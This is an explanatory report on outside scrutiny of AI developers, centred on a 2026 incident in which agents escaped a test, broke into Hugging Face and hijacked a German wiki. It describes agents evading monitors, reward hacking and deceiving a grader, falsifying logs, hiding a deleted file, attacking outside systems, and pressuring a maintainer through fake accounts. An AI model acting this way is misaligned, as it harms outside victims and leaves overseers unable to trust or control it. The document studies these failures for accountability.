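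How worrying this is depends on whether a model can hide reasoning that it needs. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal such reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may be able to hide only misbehaviour simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. But Astra can do many more tasks this way than earlier models could. OpenAI also instructed it to sabotage a replica of company systems without alerting the monitors. A sensitive monitor with access to both the trace and the actions caught nearly every attempt, but the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

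OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also saw Astra sometimes try to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitor. The company has not found the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise what Astra wrote in its traces. It released the model because other tests showed Astra breaking rules less often than Sol.

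These two findings are harder to separate than that reasoning suggests. In the replay of internal tasks, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the traces, so less revealing traces could account for some of the drop in flags. They can't account for all of the improvement, because Astra also did better on tests that scored its actions. In one, an automatic reviewer refused to let the model do something, and OpenAI checked whether the model tried to do it anyway. Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra in none. The public can weigh this evidence only because OpenAI published an unflattering result that outsiders could not have measured without the raw traces.

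### Tests that models recognise, and models that change

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the replay of internal tasks, Astra's traces showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. In Apollo's tests, the figure reached 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

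UK AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behavior. A member of the public who ran similar tests would see the attacks but would not see that Astra suspected the environment was fake.

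Results can also go out of date without warning. A developer can change a model's weights, filters or standing instructions while keeping its name. OpenAI notes in its system card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Researchers can sometimes request a version identified by date, but only while the developer keeps it running. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to superseded models so that others can repeat an evaluation.

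Outsiders cannot use a public interface to test a model still in development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators to address this.

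### What black-box tests can establish

Despite these obstacles, outsiders have learned a good deal about common misbehaviour. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the source of the cheating rates compared with disclosure scores above, reports those rates for 20 models. It uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

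The rates run from 0.8% to 62.8%, and the seven lowest all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but that two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, did even worse.

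Outsiders can detect differences this large without a model's weights, and a business choosing an agent can act on them immediately. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it hard for developers to train models on them but also makes it harder for other researchers to check whether the scenarios are fair. Gray Swan has working ties to at least one company it ranks. It tested Astra's resistance to malicious instructions in collaboration with OpenAI, though it publishes a policy on its independence. The scores are best read as comparisons between models, because the 25 scenarios are not a sample of what customers ask for, and a few repeats of each are unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs.

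Outsiders can also use black-box experiments to investigate why models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether agents pick up cheating from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. "Reward hacking" means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to use tricks to get past the test, and to report a task they could not complete as specified. Vaid accessed the closed models through their developers' ordinary programming interfaces, and about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

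When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could see one another's submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the "accepted" label. When Vaid added a note that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Another part probably came from seeing a method that worked, since many agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

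Vaid also tried to stop cheating from spreading. In networks of 256 agents, one planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds, but only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

Vaid changed one feature at a time and measured the result, which is stronger evidence about causes than a trace would be, because the reasons a model writes down may not be its real ones. The evidence is still limited, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and AI models did the final reading of submissions for signs of cheating. We don't yet know how often a first cheat arises among agents that customers are using, and researchers would look for that in the developers' logs.

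Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw the cheat accepted. By the arithmetic above, 84 clean runs rule out only copying rates above about 3.5%. Model rankings can also reverse when the set-up changes. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

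Researchers who cannot look inside closed models can study open-weight ones instead. With enough computing power, they can run 30,000 tests without a usage limit, and nobody can change the model halfway through. They can also examine the model's internal activity. Vaid did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, by training a detector to recognise the activity that occurs when the model is told that cheating is allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, the activity averaged 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. This fits the idea that models treat acceptance as permission, but the support is weak because the margins of error overlap.

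Only a closed model's developer, or someone with deeper access, can find out whether the same thing happens inside it. The behaviour does carry over to some extent. Vaid found that an accepted cheat increased cheating in both open models tested and in every OpenAI model, but not in Claude Opus 5.5. The size of the effect varied even among OpenAI's models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. A fault in an open model is therefore a good reason to test closed models for it, but it gives a poor estimate of how often they will show it.

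Open weights also leave much of the table's lower half unanswered. Developers rarely publish the training data along with the weights, so a researcher who finds a habit in the model may be unable to trace it to its source. Usage logs are even harder to obtain than for a closed model. People run open-weight models on their own computers or through many hosting companies, so nobody, including the developer, has a complete record. If a closed model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, the company that runs it could at least count the cases.

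### Protection for independent testers

Researchers often have to provoke misbehaviour to find it, and a developer may not distinguish a researcher probing a safeguard from a customer trying to defeat it. Terms of use commonly forbid both. In January 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney had banned Southen after he showed its image generator producing near-copies of scenes from films.

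Later that year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow set rules for disclosing their findings. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would protect those researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for them, or by offering a fair appeal. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute for independent access, partly because the company's own incentives influence them.

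People who want to misuse a model could claim protection as researchers. Tying protection to conduct would reduce this risk, since someone who never reports a flaw, or who uses one to harm others, would not qualify. Doubtful cases would still take judgement, and the company's interest in the outcome is a reason to involve an independent body.

Protecting researchers does little good if nobody acts on their reports. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group, including specialists in software security and law, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of engagement for researchers. They also wanted developers to run broad disclosure programmes, modelled on the bounties that software companies pay for security bugs. Because many flaws affect several companies' models, they called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone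 it concerns. A researcher who discovered that one model rewrites tests could then alert all the developers at once.

Shared reporting could also help researchers find rare faults. Thirty researchers who each ran 1,000 comparable tests would together have the 30,000 runs needed to catch a one-in-10,000 fault. But to estimate how common the fault is, they would also have to report the runs in which nothing went wrong, which flaw reports normally leave out.

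## What did the 2026 agent incidents show about who gets to investigate?

A model that OpenAI never released carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and coordinated the attack through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's systems. The public learned about this in pieces over two months, first from Hugging Face, then from OpenAI and three researchers it had invited in, and finally from volunteers who searched the web for traces of other incidents.

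### The victim's notice and OpenAI's admission

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. By then it had worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, reconstructed the steps from a log of more than 17,000 events, and gone to law enforcement. But it did not know whose model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. The attack had in fact come from a developer's tests of its own models.

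Closed models also hampered Hugging Face's investigation. When its staff gave the attack data to commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers.

OpenAI later published a day-by-day account of how it discovered its own role. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

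On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. It identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" that it did not name, and credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The team did detect the activity on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the break-in, which had ended six days earlier.

Further details came slowly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. Five days later, OpenAI said the pre-release model was a research prototype it had never planned to release, and that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) contrasted this seven-bullet-point update with Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction, to which OpenAI had contributed. OpenAI staff first publicly described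 the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's full technical report, published on 26 August, shows that staff had seen warning signs for about six weeks before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both at around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

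On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and reported a flaw to the software's maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

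Nobody outside OpenAI could have reported any of this, and the company deserves some credit for publishing an account that makes it look bad. But its wording is not entirely consistent. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a blog post the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI also claims in the blog post that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Outsiders have had no chance to check this. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning traces, but it had not switched them on for these tests. If the claim is right, the remedy is fairly simple. But OpenAI made the calculation after tuning its monitors with hindsight from the investigation, and the outside researchers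 it invited were not asked to assess its safeguards.

### The terms of METR's investigation

Those researchers published their findings on 26 August too, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the three, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

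OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all of the transcripts that the researchers read date from 7 July or later, which is why critics describe the scope as a single week. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
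- whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour

The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

Under the agreement, the researchers were not to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued until 19 July, fell outside the agreed dates.

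Within these limits, OpenAI gave the researchers more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and full reasoning trace. The researchers also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models for its analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR marked the important cuts and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions.

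METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and it worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. It acknowledged that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

### What six days produced

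The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that its models broke in to obtain solutions to the test. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board, but they believed the scorer would reject answers they had not earned. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check.

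The two explanations suggest different remedies. A developer that thinks its agents are trying to steal answers can guard the answers more closely, but that does little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to deceive the grader.

The investigators also had to consider whether the agents had falsified the evidence. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out more sophisticated falsification.

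METR checked whether the data was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations of this set in a draft, OpenAI provided 1,196 more, with some overlap, using a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not hide a large part of that week's activity.

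The analysis itself was less reliable. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent did not make clear that the behaviour it was describing was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had.

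### METR's own standard

METR had published its view of what a proper investigation requires in late July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Developers would log cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The table compares the access METR wanted with what it got.

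| METR's July proposal | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
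| Searches of training data for earlier cases | Outside the agreed scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to find what caused the behaviour (for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the agreed scope |
| An assessment of whether the planned remedies would work | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The most important gap is that METR could not send a single request to the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model before the researchers arrived, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The safety reason is obvious, since the model had just broken into two companies' systems, but a developer can keep a dangerous model locked away and still allow supervised experiments on an isolated machine. Without such experiments, nobody can find out whether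 the model would attack again if its instructions changed slightly, or whether it would have stopped if a person had objected.

METR had also recognised in July that a narrower first investigation could get basic facts to the public sooner. Its work at OpenAI fits that description, but by METR's own standard a full investigation would still need to follow.

### A precedent or a limited audit?

METR thanked OpenAI for sharing so much so early and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". METR had grounds for this praise, because OpenAI let outsiders read unredacted reasoning traces during its own investigation, twice gave them more time, and allowed them to publish a report that contradicted its earlier account of the motive.

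The critics focused on who had set the terms. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to a plane crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get only days to read the logs. The comparison does not fit the transcripts, which OpenAI preserved and METR was able to check. It fits the main model better, although OpenAI locked that model away rather than destroying it.

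David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected more broadly that groups such as METR can work inside a company only for as long as it lets them, so they have to consider how much they can criticize it without losing access. METR's remarks about its own drafting support this. Krueger wanted dozens of investigators with no relationship to the company to have as much time and access as they needed.

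Members of Congress made the same complaint. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their recent incidents, including the logs. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar called both replies insufficient and objected to the "limited scope" of the investigation at OpenAI.

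Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and whether they had unrestricted access to the logs for the entire operation. He also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and gave the company until 24 September to answer. The day after Blumenthal's letter, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with 16 other questions, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

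METR's report answers part of Blumenthal's question about access. The investigators could ask for more data and several times got it, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

OpenAI's public replies did not address the terms in detail. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), which covered inquiries by Hawley and another senator, quoted a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report". A week earlier, OpenAI had stressed in another statement that it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the developer should choose the dates and the questions.

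### What volunteers found on an abandoned website

The effect of those choices became clear nine days after the August reports. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported that agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The agents used its pages to swap answers to a task, tips for getting around restrictions and ways to hide what they were doing. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had found the pages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents.

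The two researchers told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits. Their summary, quoted in Import AI (2026), gives 18,000 posts, and Blumenthal's letter refers to nearly 20,000. A timeline by the programmer Simon Willison dates the first wiki posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them and cleaned up on 2 June, but two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief flurry at the start of July.

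The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI through circumstantial evidence. About half of the accounts had names that suggested the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and visitors connected with OpenAI had come to the site. A less conspicuous group of agents, or one with neutral names, would have been much harder to trace.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that company officials had known for weeks and kept quiet. The Nightingale researchers suspect that OpenAI found out in June, because the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. Four people also told Reuters that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its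 legal team had discouraged investigation.

OpenAI argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. This is correct under the scope OpenAI had chosen. METR had wanted investigations to cover whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, but the agreement excluded that question. If the agreement had included it, the researchers might have heard about the wiki in August from OpenAI's own staff.

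OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* took the point seriously, noting that a dormant wiki full of agent posts does not fit neatly into any category in European reporting rules. OpenAI had nevertheless sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, although the Commission would not say when. The Commission may therefore have known about the wiki before the public did.

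Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had identified several more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding new sites the next day. They could do this only because the agents had written on public pages, and searching the web cannot reveal misbehaviour that stays inside a developer's network.

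### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

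That last finding would be especially useful to check independently, because it distinguishes a reckless model from a deceptive one and the developer has an interest in the answer. METR did review Anthropic's evidence that October, but for a broader purpose: to assess the company's claim, in a risk report, that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR thought the claim was probably right, but examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led it to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

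A fifth case involved an Anthropic model in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. During the July test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It reported that no harm resulted.

The institute was therefore investigating a failure in its own test, which gave it a reason to play the incident down. But it could run the same model through the scenario again and change one detail at a time, which METR could not do with OpenAI's main model. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This suggests that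 the problem was not simply ignorance of the harm. Transcripts alone would be much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

Anthropic published a separate assessment of the same incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The public can therefore compare accounts from two organisations with different interests. For most of what happened inside OpenAI before July, the public has only OpenAI's account.

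### If no outsider had been harmed

If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the company would probably still have found them, but whether it would have told anyone is less certain. The alert on 19 July came from its own monitoring and concerned its own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face.

The earlier warnings give the best indication of what OpenAI discloses without outside pressure. Staff saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, and discovered the takeover of an internal service in early July. OpenAI told a software supplier about the flaw that the agents had used, but it did not describe the agents' conduct publicly until August, when it was already under pressure over Hugging Face. The wiki incident caused no serious damage, though an outside moderator had to clear up the posts, and OpenAI said nothing about it until journalists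 called. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

Some information would probably have come out anyway. In May 2026, before the July incidents, METR published a report on 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, using non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers can evidently be persuaded to share internal failures with an outside group when no victim is involved. However, a survey like this gives less detail about each case than a full investigation would. An embedded evaluator, of the kind developers have since committed to hosting, might also have seen the warnings in May without waiting for a victim.

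On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for disclosing misbehaviour, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. The six reports did increase disclosure, but they came 12 days after the Reuters story, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would have published without outside pressure. OpenAI also decides which cases qualify under the framework.

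Casar had written to Anthropic in August to ask for the equivalent information: how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, and whether Anthropic had told the public, any government body or anyone affected. According to Casar's office, Anthropic's reply did not address the question. All four incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer had reached someone else's systems.

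## What reasons do developers have for secrecy, and how far do they reach?

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of what they know. Most of these reasons concern how they build and protect their models, and they justify far less secrecy about how the models behave.

### Trade secrets

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model does not want competitors to learn its methods for nothing. American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A model's architecture, data recipe and training method clearly fit this definition. Charnock and colleagues also count some facts about internal deployment as sensitive. A breakdown of how a company uses its computing power could expose its research strategy, and details of a model's family could alert rivals to a new training run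 long before launch. They suggest giving such facts to regulators first and publishing them after a short delay.

How often a model cheats is much harder to call a trade secret. Competitors can buy access to a released model and measure the rate themselves, and they could not learn from the figure how to build the model. A developer may still want to hide the rate to protect its reputation, because customers might leave.

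A warning can help rivals even if it contains no technical detail. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) modelled a lab that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn people who could defend against it. A competitor sees the warning, infers that the lab may be ahead, and decides whether to make its own next investment sooner. If the danger is a strong enough sign of progress, some warnings lead the competitor to do so. This hurts advanced labs most, so in the model they stay silent more often.

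In this model, rewarding labs for reporting leads them to issue more warnings, but it also makes the competitor more likely to hurry after each one. The competitor hurries only some of the time, which it would do only if its belief about the lab's progress left it exactly undecided, so that belief stays the same. Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the hurrying. These results come from equations, not observations of real labs, and they concern warnings that signal progress. News that an AI model tampers with tests gives a competitor little reason to speed up, whereas news that agents broke into another company also reveals what they can do.

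### Theft, misuse and leaked tests

Charnock and colleagues also warn that describing the defences around a model's weights could show thieves where to attack. This is a reason to keep exact security arrangements secret, but not general descriptions, which most companies in the Transparency Index already publish.

People planning harm could use details of a safeguard to get around it. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish safeguards, which catch violations, from alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves. A developer can usually describe its alignment practices without revealing a specific weakness. A misaligned model could also exploit details of its safeguards. Developers gather training text from the internet, so a published description of a monitor may end up in the next model's training data.

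Security specialists have long distrusted protection that depends on keeping its workings secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies their experience to AI. In software, researchers commonly report a flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish. That practice grew out of years of hostility between companies and researchers. AI researchers now face similar resistance, including instructions to redact their findings.

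The risk of misuse justifies a delay in disclosing a flaw that the developer can fix, and lasting secrecy for material such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A company can still announce that its model gives such help without publishing the instructions. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that this news must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately.

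The risk that test questions leak into training data is a good reason to withhold questions and answers, but not scores, the number of runs or a description of what the test measures.

### Why copiers want reasoning traces

Distillation gives developers a reason to hide reasoning traces in particular. Suppose a company wants a small model to solve hard mathematics problems. It can train the model on a stronger model's final answers, but an answer may be just a number, with no indication of how it was reached. A full trace contains the intermediate steps, which the small model can learn to imitate. The company also avoids much of the expensive trial and error through which the stronger model learned to reason.

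Copying sometimes takes only thousands of examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples. The excerpts that OpenAI kept out of METR's public report on the Hugging Face attack would have made a tiny training set even by that standard, though they might still have revealed something about how OpenAI trains its models.

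OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, named "competitive advantage" among its reasons for hiding raw traces. It also gave a safety reason. OpenAI wanted the model to express its thoughts freely so that monitors could read them, which meant not training the traces to follow its policies. It did not want to show customers the unfiltered result. A company that displays traces has an incentive to train the model to make them presentable, and a model trained this way may stop revealing its misbehaviour. This is a good argument for hiding traces from customers, but not from evaluators.

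Withholding models' full reasoning has since become common. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May 2026 OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic documented a setting for returning the full text, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default.

### What the US agencies alleged

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. It argued that copying creates safety risks as well as lost business, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

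On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against those three companies and against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted and accused MiniMax of extracting reasoning traces. They also said that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data acquired through malicious distillation. They were more cautious about the state's role, alleging only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

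Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, called the US accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had answered similar charges in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the charges lacked evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. That is a weak defence if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

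Nobody has shown publicly how much the copying helped. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The number of exchanges measures how much a company took, but not how much its model improved. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities gained this way might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

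Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors. American companies disagree about it. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter in which 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, defended distillation as a widely used technique. OpenAI signed later, and Anthropic did not sign.

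### What hidden traces cost researchers

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning traces caught far more than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Its comparison with other companies' models covered only three that provided full traces: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Secrecy about traces therefore limits even a leading developer's research on its rivals' models.

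*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) planted misleading hints in questions to measure how much a monitor of open-weight models misses when it reads only their answers. It missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and more than 90% for two of the models. Traces are also incomplete evidence, since in 11.8% of cases neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

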